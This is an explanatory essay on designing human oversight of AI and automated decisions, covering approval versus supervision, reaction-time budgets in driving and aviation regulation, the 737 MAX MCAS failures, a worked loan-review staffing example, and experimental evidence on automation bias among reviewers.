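The catalogue's wording could be correct if it describes a whole application. An application usually makes several kinds of decisions, and a person may have to approve some but only be able to override others. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change but chooses a new route around traffic unless she objects. In an emergency, it brakes too fast for her to intervene. The driver takes part in some of the car's decisions and corrects others. But if a certificate described the whole car as "human-in-the-loop", a buyer would not know which decisions need the driver's approval.

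The catalogue's example of personalised recommendations has this problem. A film plays only when the viewer clicks on it, but nobody approved the order in which the films appeared. Similarly, the retailer's software may need the recruiter's approval for every invitation while its ranking hides 180 applicants without anyone's approval. The provider should therefore list the application's decisions, including what to show, and apply the test to each.

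### When a supervisor can still act

Baum and Laux distinguish three forms of on-the-loop supervision by timing. In synchronous supervision, a person watches the system as it works and can intervene at once. In asynchronous supervision, she reviews its work periodically, perhaps from daily logs or in a weekly audit, and changes its future behavior, for example by adjusting its parameters or having it retrained. In anticipatory supervision, she sets limits before the system acts and revises them when she sees the results. This differs from ordinary design because she can revise the limits. For example, the driver who cannot interrupt emergency braking could still adjust how sensitive it is.

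Whether a decision has taken effect before its review matters more than the time between the output and the review. If a company holds its decisions until someone has reviewed the week's batch, Baum and Laux class the review as "synchronous with latency", because the reviewer can still stop each decision. She is a gate if the batch cannot be released without her signature. If it is released every Friday unless she objects, she is a switch, and the whole batch goes out unchecked when she is off sick that day.

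Later review doesn't fit neatly into the three timings because it can serve two purposes. Asynchronous supervision, as Baum and Laux describe it, improves later decisions, while the catalogue's human-on-the-loop level relies on people correcting individual decisions after the fact. A weekly audit that leads to a better model doesn't help an applicant the old model rejected unless someone also reopens her case. A provider that relies on later review should therefore state whether the reviewer corrects the model, the individual decision or both.

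Anticipatory supervision also blurs the catalogue's lowest level of human involvement. The catalogue lists a robot vacuum cleaner as out of the loop, even though its owner may mark rooms it must not enter and redraw the boundaries after watching it work. Baum and Laux could count those boundaries as on-the-loop control. The label matters more for software that acts faster than any person can follow, because limits set in advance may be the only control available.

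### Automation scales and aviation's levels

Engineers ranked systems by their level of automation long before anyone certified AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) developed the scale into a tool for deciding which functions to automate and how far. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 it acts first, and the higher levels differ in whether it tells the person afterwards, up to level 10, where it ignores them.

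Baum and Laux point out that a company moving from level 5 to level 6 would no longer need anyone to act before a decision took effect, even though the step looks as small as any other on the scale.

The scale separates functions better than the catalogue's four levels do, because Parasuraman and colleagues apply it independently to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Recruitment software could score high on gathering documents and low on choosing candidates, which is more informative than one level for the whole product. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) summarises their choice of level as a trade-off between human performance, the automation's reliability and the severity of the consequences. Its example is a cockpit system that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. The system's successor takes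 control if the pilot doesn't and informs the pilot afterwards, which puts it at level 7. An approval gate would be unsuitable here because the aircraft would crash while the system waited.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) treats human control and computer automation as separate dimensions and recommends designing for high levels of both. It rejects any single scale from human control to computer autonomy, because such a scale implies that more of one means less of the other. For example, recruitment software could check every document unaided and still let the recruiter change the criteria, inspect any result and pause the process. This is a useful corrective for designers, but it does not settle whether a particular rejection needs the recruiter's approval before it takes effect.

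The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI by how much authority the person keeps. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the end user has full authority at Level 1, where the system helps to present information (1A) or supports a decision (1B). At Level 2A, the system can carry out actions, and the user can cross-check and override all of them. At 2B, the system shares authority with the user, like a virtual co-pilot. At 3A, the user can override the system only when safety or security requires it, for example by ending the flight of one drone in a fleet after an alert. At 3B, no user is involved. EASA (2026) proposed a new issue of the paper that extends the guidance to Level 3, and took comments on it until 12 August.

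The aviation levels also do not distinguish systems that need a person's approval before acting from those that act unless a person stops them. Level 2A covers both a system that configures the aircraft for an approach after the pilot has decided on it and an automatic landing that continues unless the pilot breaks it off.

Other fields could usefully borrow EASA's strict rules for classifying systems. If several levels apply to a system, the highest one counts, even when the crew uses the system more cautiously. When in doubt, the manufacturer assumes the higher level. EASA also tells manufacturers to classify the user's task as a whole rather than divide it into small functions. That makes sense for deciding how much evidence a product needs, but to write the oversight requirement, the designer still has to consider each decision separately.

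### Approving every case or supervising well

For high-risk uses, Spain's AI agency, AESIA, advises that a person should usually validate each action before it takes effect, even if there are many actions. Its guide, revised in December 2025, doesn't particularly recommend supervision after the fact, because harm to people's fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. The deployer chooses the level of supervision, and the provider builds the mechanisms for it. The guide is not binding, and AESIA plans to update it in line with the Digital Omnibus.

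AESIA's guide applies its advice to two invented cases. In one, software proposes how much aid a family should receive, and an official validates the amount. In the other, software proposes the next dose for an insulin pump, and a doctor approves or adjusts it before the patient fills the pump. Approval suits both cases because the decision can wait. A pump that corrected its dose every few minutes could not wait for a doctor each time, and the guide offers little advice on designing one beyond its general requirement for immediate deactivation.

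Baum and Laux doubt that approval protects people as well as it appears to. A reviewer who must click "approve" before each case can proceed, and does so without judging it, provides no meaningful oversight. They argue that a supervisor who is prepared and equipped to intervene may protect people better, even if she isn't involved in most decisions. In their view, the oversight that Article 14 requires is always an on-the-loop role, because a reviewer whose approval keeps the process running is part of that process and would be overseeing her own work. They cite experiments by Green and Chen in which seeing an algorithm's risk assessments changed people's decisions and sometimes made them less accurate or less fair, although the people formally had the final say.

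This argument shows that requiring approval is not enough, but not that supervision is better, because it compares supervision done well with approval done badly. A bank with careless approvers would probably have careless supervisors too. Baum and Laux concede that supervision is hard to do well. Drawing on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", they note that effective oversight can be harder for a supervisor because she must stay alert to a process she takes no part in.

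Long exposure to a system can also weaken both arrangements. Baum and Laux distinguish a person who forms her own judgement and then weighs the system's output from one who thinks through the system. A judge who reads a risk score alongside the case file does the first. A clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for years may have come to do the second, recognising danger by the system's criteria. Even when she overrides it, she draws partly on its model of the patient.

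Part of the disagreement is over what "human-on-the-loop" means. AESIA uses the term only for review after the system has acted, while Baum and Laux also use it for live supervision, in which a person can stop a decision before it takes effect. AESIA's argument that some harm is hard to reverse is a strong objection to review after the fact, but a much weaker one to live supervision if the person can intervene in time.

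In *Human oversight of AI systems*, published by In Principle, Krzysztof Wojdyło, a lawyer at Wardyński & Partners, argues that the oversight an AI system needs depends mainly on whether people can undo its output. If they can't, he argues, someone must be able to examine every case before the output takes effect. He imagines software that watches several thousand students during an exam and can expel those it suspects of cheating. An expelled student loses the chance to sit the exam, so a supervisor needs enough time to examine each case first. If people can undo the output, he thinks it may be enough to review selected cases later, such as those that the affected people contest, and he recommends periodically testing others.

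This is more useful than one rule for all high-risk systems, but reversibility is a matter of degree. The retailer can withdraw a rejection letter, yet by then someone else may have the job. Reviewing only contested decisions also favours people who know that software was involved and have the confidence to complain. Wojdyło accepts that prior checks could be very difficult in critical infrastructure, and that some systems may have to run more slowly to allow real oversight.

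His exam example still leaves open whether the software should wait for the supervisor to confirm an expulsion or expel the student after two minutes unless the supervisor objects. The better choice depends on which mistake does less harm if nobody is watching. A suspected cheat who finishes the exam can be investigated the following week, but an innocent student who is expelled cannot get the lost exam time back, so the software should wait. When an aircraft is heading for the ground, waiting is more dangerous, so the system should act and let the pilot overrule it. In both cases, the choice is the same whether or not the law classifies the system as high-risk.

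Whichever decisions need approval, the person approving them needs a role she can perform. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested asking applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

### Worked example: screening loan applications

A hypothetical bank has eight reviewers and receives 1,200 consumer loan applications each working day. Its AI application reads each one and recommends approval or refusal. On average, 5% of the recommendations are wrong, meaning that a careful loan officer with the complete file and enough time would decide the other way. That makes 60 wrong recommendations a day, mixed in with 1,140 correct ones.

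The bank rates the protection requirement as high because a refusal can stop someone from buying the car she needs for work, and a loan she cannot afford can restrict her for years. A refused customer may well meet similar software at other lenders, so the option of applying elsewhere may not justify a medium rating. The bank would also gain little from a medium rating, since it would lead to the same examination.

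The task analysis shows that reviewers see the recommendation and a short summary before they open the file, so the software influences what they look for. Customers see only a letter. If the application failed on a Monday morning, eight reviewers used to starting from a recommendation would face 1,200 files without one. The bank has to find out how many files they could decide without the software, and check again each year, because newer staff may never have assessed a loan without it. The bank should also consider a partial shutdown in which the software keeps checking for missing documents but stops making recommendations.

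The bank gets conflicting advice on the level of autonomy. Poretschkin and colleagues list automated credit decisions as an example of human-on-the-loop, while AESIA would have a person validate each one. The bank considers a compromise in which recommendations become final at five o'clock unless a reviewer objects. This might work on a normal day, but if four reviewers were ill, hundreds of unread recommendations would become decisions and nothing would look unusual. If each decision required a reviewer's approval, the same files would wait in a queue that everyone could see. Delay also harms customers, but the bank can notice it and apologise, whereas it may never learn of a wrong refusal.

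The bank chooses human-in-the-loop review for approvals as well as refusals, because a customer who has spent the money cannot easily undo the loan. Reviewing only refusals would take less work, but every wrong approval would go through. Reviewing both gives each reviewer 150 files a day, and before committing to this, the bank must work out whether reviewers would have time for judgement. If they wouldn't, it has to hire more reviewers, take fewer applications, or review fewer kinds of decision and justify the change. It cannot claim human-in-the-loop review if reviewers click through files without assessing them.

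"A human reviews all AI decisions" would be a poor way to write the requirement, because nobody could say what would breach it. A testable version reads:

- The system sends no approval or refusal, and pays out no loan, until an authorised reviewer has recorded a decision on that application.
- If no reviewer acts, the application stays undecided. No timer, batch process or backlog rule may decide it.
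- A reviewer can decide against the recommendation in as many steps as it takes to follow it, and without a colleague's permission.
- The log records the recommendation, the reviewer's decision, the reviewer's identity and the time of each step.

An assessor can check most of this in a few days. She enters 20 test applications, keeps the reviewers away from them for two working days, and looks for any letter, payment or change of status. If she finds one, the gate has failed. She then asks reviewers to decide ten cases against the recommendation, counts the steps this takes, and confirms that the letters match the reviewers' decisions.

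A reviewer who agreed with all 150 recommendations without opening a file would still pass this test. The bank therefore adds a supervisor who approves no loans herself. Each week she rereads a sample of decided files and looks for patterns across reviewers. She can also suspend the recommendations. Baum and Laux suggest this kind of layered oversight when the people in the process cannot be independent of it. The bank must also set a minimum for how many of the 60 wrong recommendations its reviewers have to catch, based on evidence of what reviewers can achieve.

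## Checking that a person has time to judge and act

The power to approve or stop a decision is useless to a person who cannot judge the case before the decision takes effect. Before promising human control, a provider should therefore check that the total time a person needs to judge the case and act is shorter than the time left before harm becomes irreversible. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so.

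### The reaction-time budget

To react, a person must notice that something needs attention, understand what is happening, decide what to do, and act. The time budget must also cover how long the system takes to detect the problem and raise an alert, and how long the person's action takes to have an effect. A driver who would have stopped two metres short of an obstacle will hit it if she starts braking a second later.

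One version of the exam software from the previous section expels a suspected cheat after two minutes unless the supervisor objects. If she needs 20 seconds to notice the alert, 60 to watch the recording, 30 to decide and 10 to enter an objection, she has just enough time to handle one suspect in the two minutes.

Now suppose that thirty alerts arrive at random during a two-hour exam, and that she takes each one if she is free. About ten will arrive while she is busy with another student, and the software will expel those ten students without anyone having looked at the recordings. Yet she will be idle for two thirds of the exam. A person can therefore have a light average workload and still miss many alerts, so the provider has to check what happens when alerts coincide.

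DIN's contents list for the draft European standard on human oversight puts the reaction timeframe before the selection of measures. That is the right order, because a team that has already built a stop button may assume that someone will have time to press it. Later headings cover "Overload and conflict" and then the review of oversight assignments. Assignments need review because a time budget calculated for thirty alerts is out of date once the exam has twice as many candidates.

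### When the person needs longer than the time available

The simplest remedy is to slow the process, for example by holding every expulsion until the supervisor confirms it. A designer should try this first whenever waiting does little harm.

If the process can't wait for a person's decision, people can limit in advance what the system may do. The software might be allowed to flag a student or record the screen, but never to end an exam. The supervisor then uses her judgement to set the limits, when she has days to think about them. Later review of the results, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, can improve those limits but comes too late for the students already affected.

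A third remedy is an automatic fallback that takes the system to a safe state when nobody responds. It works for a car that can pull over, but not for a system with no safe state. If none of these remedies reduces the risk enough, the provider should not put the system into use, at least for that task.

A provider may also claim that real-time intervention is technically infeasible, which the draft standard covers under a separate heading. An assessor should accept this claim only when the process is too fast for anyone to intervene, such as one that takes a tenth of a second. The exam supervisor lacks time only because of how someone designed the software and staffed the room, so the obstacle is the provider's budget.

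### Ten seconds to take back the wheel

Car regulators have quantified these remedies. An automated lane keeping system steers, brakes and accelerates on motorway-type roads without further input from the driver, who may do something else. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for approving these systems. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. It originally capped the speed at 60 km/h and now allows up to 130 km/h, but a car going faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safe stopping place.

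When the driver must take over, the system issues a transition demand, with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. Within four seconds, the warning must escalate and, if the car is moving, include a vibration or similar physical cue. The system keeps driving throughout. If the driver doesn't take over, it starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which brings the car to a standstill with the hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand began before starting this manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure.

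At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², the most the system should normally aim for in this manoeuvre, takes another nine seconds and about 160 metres. If the driver doesn't respond, the car could therefore travel more than half a kilometre between the first warning and coming to a stop. For events known in advance, such as the driver's motorway exit, the regulation requires the demand to come early enough for the car to stop before reaching them.

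The system can't always give the driver ten seconds' notice. If it detects a blocked lane 200 metres ahead at 130 km/h, the car will get there in under six seconds, so the regulation requires the system itself to be able to stop the car behind the obstacle.

Some events leave even less time. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid a collision provided that the vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the time to collision is longer than

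*v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where *v* is the difference in speed. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s², and the second leaves about a third of a second for everything that comes before it. For a difference of 36 km/h, or 10 m/s, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds. A driver looking up from a film has no part to play in this, and the regulation doesn't give her one.

To keep the driver's reaction within the time allowed, the system monitors whether she is available to take over. It must have confirmed this by at least two separate signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns her, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. It also issues one if she leaves her seat for more than a second or unfastens her belt. Any film on the car's own display stops when the demand begins, which should help her notice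 it sooner.

The ten seconds are a regulatory minimum, not a measurement of how fast drivers recover. The design tolerates slow drivers because the car stops without them, but it offers less protection against a driver who takes over quickly without understanding the situation. During a transition demand, the system can hand over control when the driver grips the wheel and it confirms that she is attentive, for example because she is looking mainly at the road. Looking at the road shows that she has noticed the demand, but not that she knows why the car issued it. An assessor should therefore measure both how soon drivers grip the wheel and how well they drive in the half-minute after a handover.

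The driver's override also has limits, although according to the regulation's introduction she can override the system "at any time". The detailed rules allow the system to reduce or suppress an input that creates an imminent risk of collision, and to delay its own deactivation until an emergency manoeuvre has removed the danger. These exceptions make sense, but a provider that advertises permanent human control would have to mention them.

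Driver assistance systems assume that the driver supervises continuously and remains responsible. According to the UN rules for these systems, as published by the European Union, drivers are likely to trust a better system more and supervise it less. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objects to the whole arrangement in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, because a driver who has watched a machine for a long time may have to intervene in a split second. The objection is hard to answer when it comes to time, because lane keeping under Regulation 157 has a fallback for a driver who reacts too late, whereas an assistance system relies on the driver to notice problems it may not have detected.

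### The 2026 rules for automated driving

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Not all of these rules are in force yet. Draft Regulation No. 185 counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object, under the notice that the United Nations (2026) sent out on 30 July.

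Manufacturers will have to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They do this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, which an authority or designated assessor reviews. The rules also cover fallback and interaction with users but prescribe no fixed test procedures, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety cases and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

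This lets manufacturers justify a time budget that suits their vehicle, and a bus without a driver's seat needs something other than a ten-second handover. But it also makes the assessor rely more on the manufacturer's reasoning. Consumer Reports (2026) told the US road safety regulator that comparison with a hypothetical human driver is insufficient without objective criteria, and that safety cases without independent review could become a paperwork exercise. It also asked that crash reports state whether the system had asked the driver to intervene. That information would let a regulator compare the time drivers had with the time the safety case assumed.

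### The 737 MAX and the pilot who would react at once

Boeing's 737 MAX was certified with a design that relied on a wrong assumption about how pilots would react. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. A high reading from either of two angle sensors could trigger it. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. They had to use two cutout switches to stop it permanently.

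Boeing's safety assessment rated unintended activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the rating depended on pilots easily recognising the fault and promptly correcting it. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would take "immediate action". Because the hazard rating determines the requirements for equipment, procedures and training, this assumption about pilots' reactions helped determine how much technical protection the aircraft got.

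Boeing tested the assumption with pilots in a simulator, but it simulated only the stabiliser movement. A faulty angle sensor would also have set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The test therefore left out most of what would make the fault hard to understand.

In October 2018 a faulty reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight. The crew countered the first nose-down movement. MCAS paused while the flaps were out, then pushed the nose down more than twenty more times in six minutes. The crew fully countered all but the last few movements. All 189 people on board died. On the same aircraft's previous flight, another crew faced the same fault and used the cutout switches after several nose-down movements. They then flew on, trimming the aircraft manually, and landed.

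In March 2019 the captain of an Ethiopian Airlines flight began to counter MCAS about three seconds after its first movement ended. The crew talked about the cutout switches and appear to have used them, but the aircraft was still out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest that the switches were no longer in the cutout position about half a minute before impact. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

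These pilots first reacted within seconds, but they took far longer to work out which of several alarms mattered and which procedure applied. Timing only their first response would have missed that delay. The Ethiopian flight also shows that acting may involve much more than flicking a switch, since the crew still had to bring a heavy aircraft under control afterwards.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. If a manufacturer assumes that pilots will respond to a failure immediately and correctly, the FAA should require it to consider every alert that could accompany the failure and, where necessary, change the design, procedures or training. The FAA should also tell foreign regulators about this requirement, develop sound methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. It should set design standards for tools that show pilots which action comes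 first, and then require those tools on large aircraft.

The FAA made its first change before these recommendations. In November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, it ordered a flight manual revision that described the symptoms and told pilots to leave the cutout switches in the cutout position. This was meant to help pilots understand the fault faster, but the second crash followed four months later. The later software redesign relied less on pilots' reactions and more on limiting in advance what the system could do. According to Air101 (2019), the FAA's deputy administrator told Congress that MCAS would compare both sensors, stay off if they differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and normally act only once. The FAA made the redesign compulsory in November 2020, when it allowed the aircraft back into service.

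### How many loan files eight people can review

The bank's loan reviewers face no such deadline, because an application stays undecided until one of them acts, but they are short of working hours. If each of the eight has 360 minutes a day for files after breaks and meetings, together they have 2,880 minutes for 1,200 applications, or 2.4 minutes per application.

The bank then times experienced loan officers working carefully on complete files and finds that a proper review takes 12 minutes. At that speed, one reviewer can handle 30 files a day and eight can handle 240. Reviewing all 1,200 daily files would take 40 people (1,200 × 12 ÷ 360).

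If the eight reviewers gave each file the time it needs, the backlog would grow by 960 applications a day and reach 4,800 by the end of the first week. To clear the queue each day, they would have to spend only a fifth of that time on each file, and nobody could tell from the bank's letters that they had done so.

Even 40 is a minimum, because the bank needs 45 if a tenth of the staff are absent on a typical day. The figure also depends heavily on each review taking 12 minutes. If the software gathered the documents so well that a review took eight, 27 people would be enough, but the bank would have to show that the quicker reviews were just as careful. It could not count time saved by giving reviewers a conclusion in the summary instead of letting them reach their own.

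The bank can hire more reviewers, review only selected decisions, or stop claiming that people approve the decisions. In the table, the software recommends refusing 300 of the 1,200 applicants.

| Option | Reviewers needed | Files reviewed each day | What the bank can honestly claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 40 | 1,200 | A person decides every application |
| Review all refusals and a sample of approvals | 12 | 300 refusals and 60 approvals | A person decides every refusal |
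| Select files to suit the present staff | 8 | 240 | A person decides the kinds of case the bank names |
| Drop the claim of approval | Depends on the supervision chosen | Samples and complaints | Software decides and people supervise it |

To keep the original promise at the present volume, the bank would have to hire 32 more people. Reviewers will miss some of the 60 wrong recommendations made each day, but even if they caught every one, the bank would be paying for four hours of review per error. The bank could instead accept only 240 applications a day, which would protect review quality but turn away most of its customers.

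Selective review takes less staff time, but its value depends on how the bank selects files. If it picked 240 at random, they would contain about 12 of the 60 wrong recommendations, and the other 48 would go through unread. Picking the files with the software's lowest confidence scores may catch more errors, but not those where the score is high. Selecting by consequence, such as refusals and very large loans, avoids that problem because the bank doesn't need to know where the software has erred. It should still review some of the remaining files at random. If it reread 60 approvals a day, it would have checked 1,200 after twenty working days, enough to notice if wrong approvals were much more common than it had thought.

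Reviewing every refusal still leaves 840 approvals a day that nobody reads. The bank can limit the harm from wrong approvals by capping the loan amount the software can approve and sending larger loans to a reviewer. It would need to budget reviewer time for those loans.

Dropping the claim is honest, and some lenders may be able to justify it. But this bank would be going against AESIA's advice and would have to defend 1,200 automated decisions a day under Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 14 of the AI Act would still apply.

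The bank's best choice is probably to hire four people, review all refusals and tell customers that software decides most approvals. Its written requirement should also limit each reviewer to 30 files a day and say that any surplus must wait. Otherwise, a manager could return to 2.4 minutes per file during the first busy week without breaking any rule.

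## How often reviewers catch AI errors

Before the bank decides how many wrong recommendations its reviewers must catch, it needs to know how many reviewers usually catch. The hit rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers detect and correct, and the false override rate is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change. In experiments, people have resisted from about a fifth to more than four fifths of the errors they saw. Much of the difference came from the kind of error and how the screen presented it.

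### Obvious errors and errors of understanding

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Each participant checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

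Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as a confused digit. They caught about 77% of the errors that used a real figure from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the rules on what counts as a valid figure, although those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that companies can count emissions from electricity in two ways, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

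The reviewers spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones. A normal working pace is therefore not evidence that a reviewer is noticing errors.

At the bank, a wrong digit in an applicant's income is an error of the first kind. Refusing a freelancer because uneven earnings were taken as a sign of poverty is more like the third, because the reviewer has to know how the bank wants such earnings assessed. If the bank set one minimum hit rate for all errors, reviewers could meet it by catching the typing mistakes. It should set a separate minimum for errors of judgement, which software is also less likely to catch by itself.

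### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Beck and colleagues studied online workers who earned £1.95 for the task, but trained professionals follow wrong advice too. In a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o on each. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

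In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the first group scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and the second scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages probably understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation because they include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points in each case they affected. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop may have been larger among those who read the bad advice.

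However, the comparison group had correct advice, so part of the gap comes from the second group not having that help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than without any AI.

People also make some of the same mistakes as the software without seeing its output. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only some, chosen at random. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its mistake 55.8% of the time with the suggestions visible and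 38.8% with them hidden.

The 17-point difference is a better estimate of over-reliance than the 55.8%, though it was not statistically significant in this small study. An assessor who counted every shared mistake as automation bias would blame the product for errors the doctors would have made anyway. Doctors also had the correct diagnosis among their top three more often with the assistant (74.6% of consultations) than without it (62.3%). One of the study's authors works for the company that sells the assistant.

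Experience only partly protects reviewers against AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

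Less experienced people may also gain most from good advice, although they are the least able to check it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminated. The researchers first asked 528 members of the public in Germany and Italy to play the applicants. These participants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers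 then trained software to predict how well an applicant would do. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. A "fair" version used neither.

Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic version. The researchers told the group with the generic version that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how gender and nationality had raised or lowered each applicant's grade.

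The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those working without AI favoured women. Those using the fair AI showed no such preference, while those using the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, and the fair AI did not remove the nationality bias.

Yet the professionals did not follow the AI blindly. When it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Over thousands of choices, this weak influence was enough to reverse the direction of the discrimination. The experiment does not show what share of AI errors reviewers catch, because hardly any single choice was clearly wrong. A recruiter could have defended each of her 12 decisions, and the pattern would have appeared only when her decisions were combined with her colleagues'.

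The professionals in this experiment earned more if the applicant they chose solved more sums or repaid more money, and received nothing extra for fairness. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, they put their employer's interests before their own view of what was fair. The experiment therefore resembles a company that rewards its recruiters for performance and mentions discrimination in the training material. A company that also rewarded fair selection might get a different result.

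Researchers at the University of Washington found a much stronger effect in a similar task. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, four of whom were equally qualified, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Without AI, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. With a race-biased AI, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, according to the summary of the study in *BiasLab* (2026). The effect was probably stronger than in the European experiment because participants had nothing else to decide by when candidates were equally qualified. In real recruitment, candidates look most alike at the shortlist stage, so a biased ranking may do the most harm there.

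### Why people accept wrong outputs

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A reviewer commits an error of commission when she follows wrong advice, for example by refusing a loan because the software recommends refusal. She commits an error of omission when she misses a problem, such as a forged payslip, because the software did not flag it.

One reason reviewers miss errors is that correcting them takes effort. Beck and colleagues required half their participants to type in a correction whenever they marked a figure as wrong. These participants marked fewer figures as wrong and accepted more errors. They also replaced fewer correct figures with wrong ones, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. The bank's rule that disagreeing must take no more steps than agreeing should therefore raise the hit rate, but it may also raise the false override rate.

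Reviewers' attitudes to AI also matter. People who liked AI and automation let more errors through, while sceptics were more accurate overall, even though they changed more correct figures. Scepticism helped partly because more than half of the scored figures were wrong. At the bank, where 95% of recommendations are correct, it could do more harm than good.

Selective agreement is a different mechanism, in which a person accepts the AI outputs that fit their prejudice and overrides those that don't. Gaudeul and colleagues asked the professionals beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred. These preferences affected their choices, but by the same amount whether they used the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. The experiment is therefore good evidence that prejudice persists when people use a fair tool, but it provides little evidence that AI makes prejudice stronger. In the Washington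 experiment, people who had shown no racial preference of their own adopted the AI's, which looks more like automation bias.

A deployer can reduce selective agreement by replacing a prejudiced recruiter, but this won't help when the bias comes from the screen, because the next recruiter will see the same ranking.

People also miss more errors when errors are rare. The best-known demonstration comes from research on visual search, not AI. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in pictures crowded with other objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. After many pictures without a tool, people gave up each search sooner.

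This makes it hard to apply the other experiments to a working office. Beck and colleagues made four of seven figures wrong, the trial in Pakistan had errors in half its cases, and the mammogram study had them in 12 of 40. The bank's software is wrong in one case out of 20. The bank's reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of errors than participants in comparable experiments, and that share may fall further as the software improves.

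### Overriding good outputs

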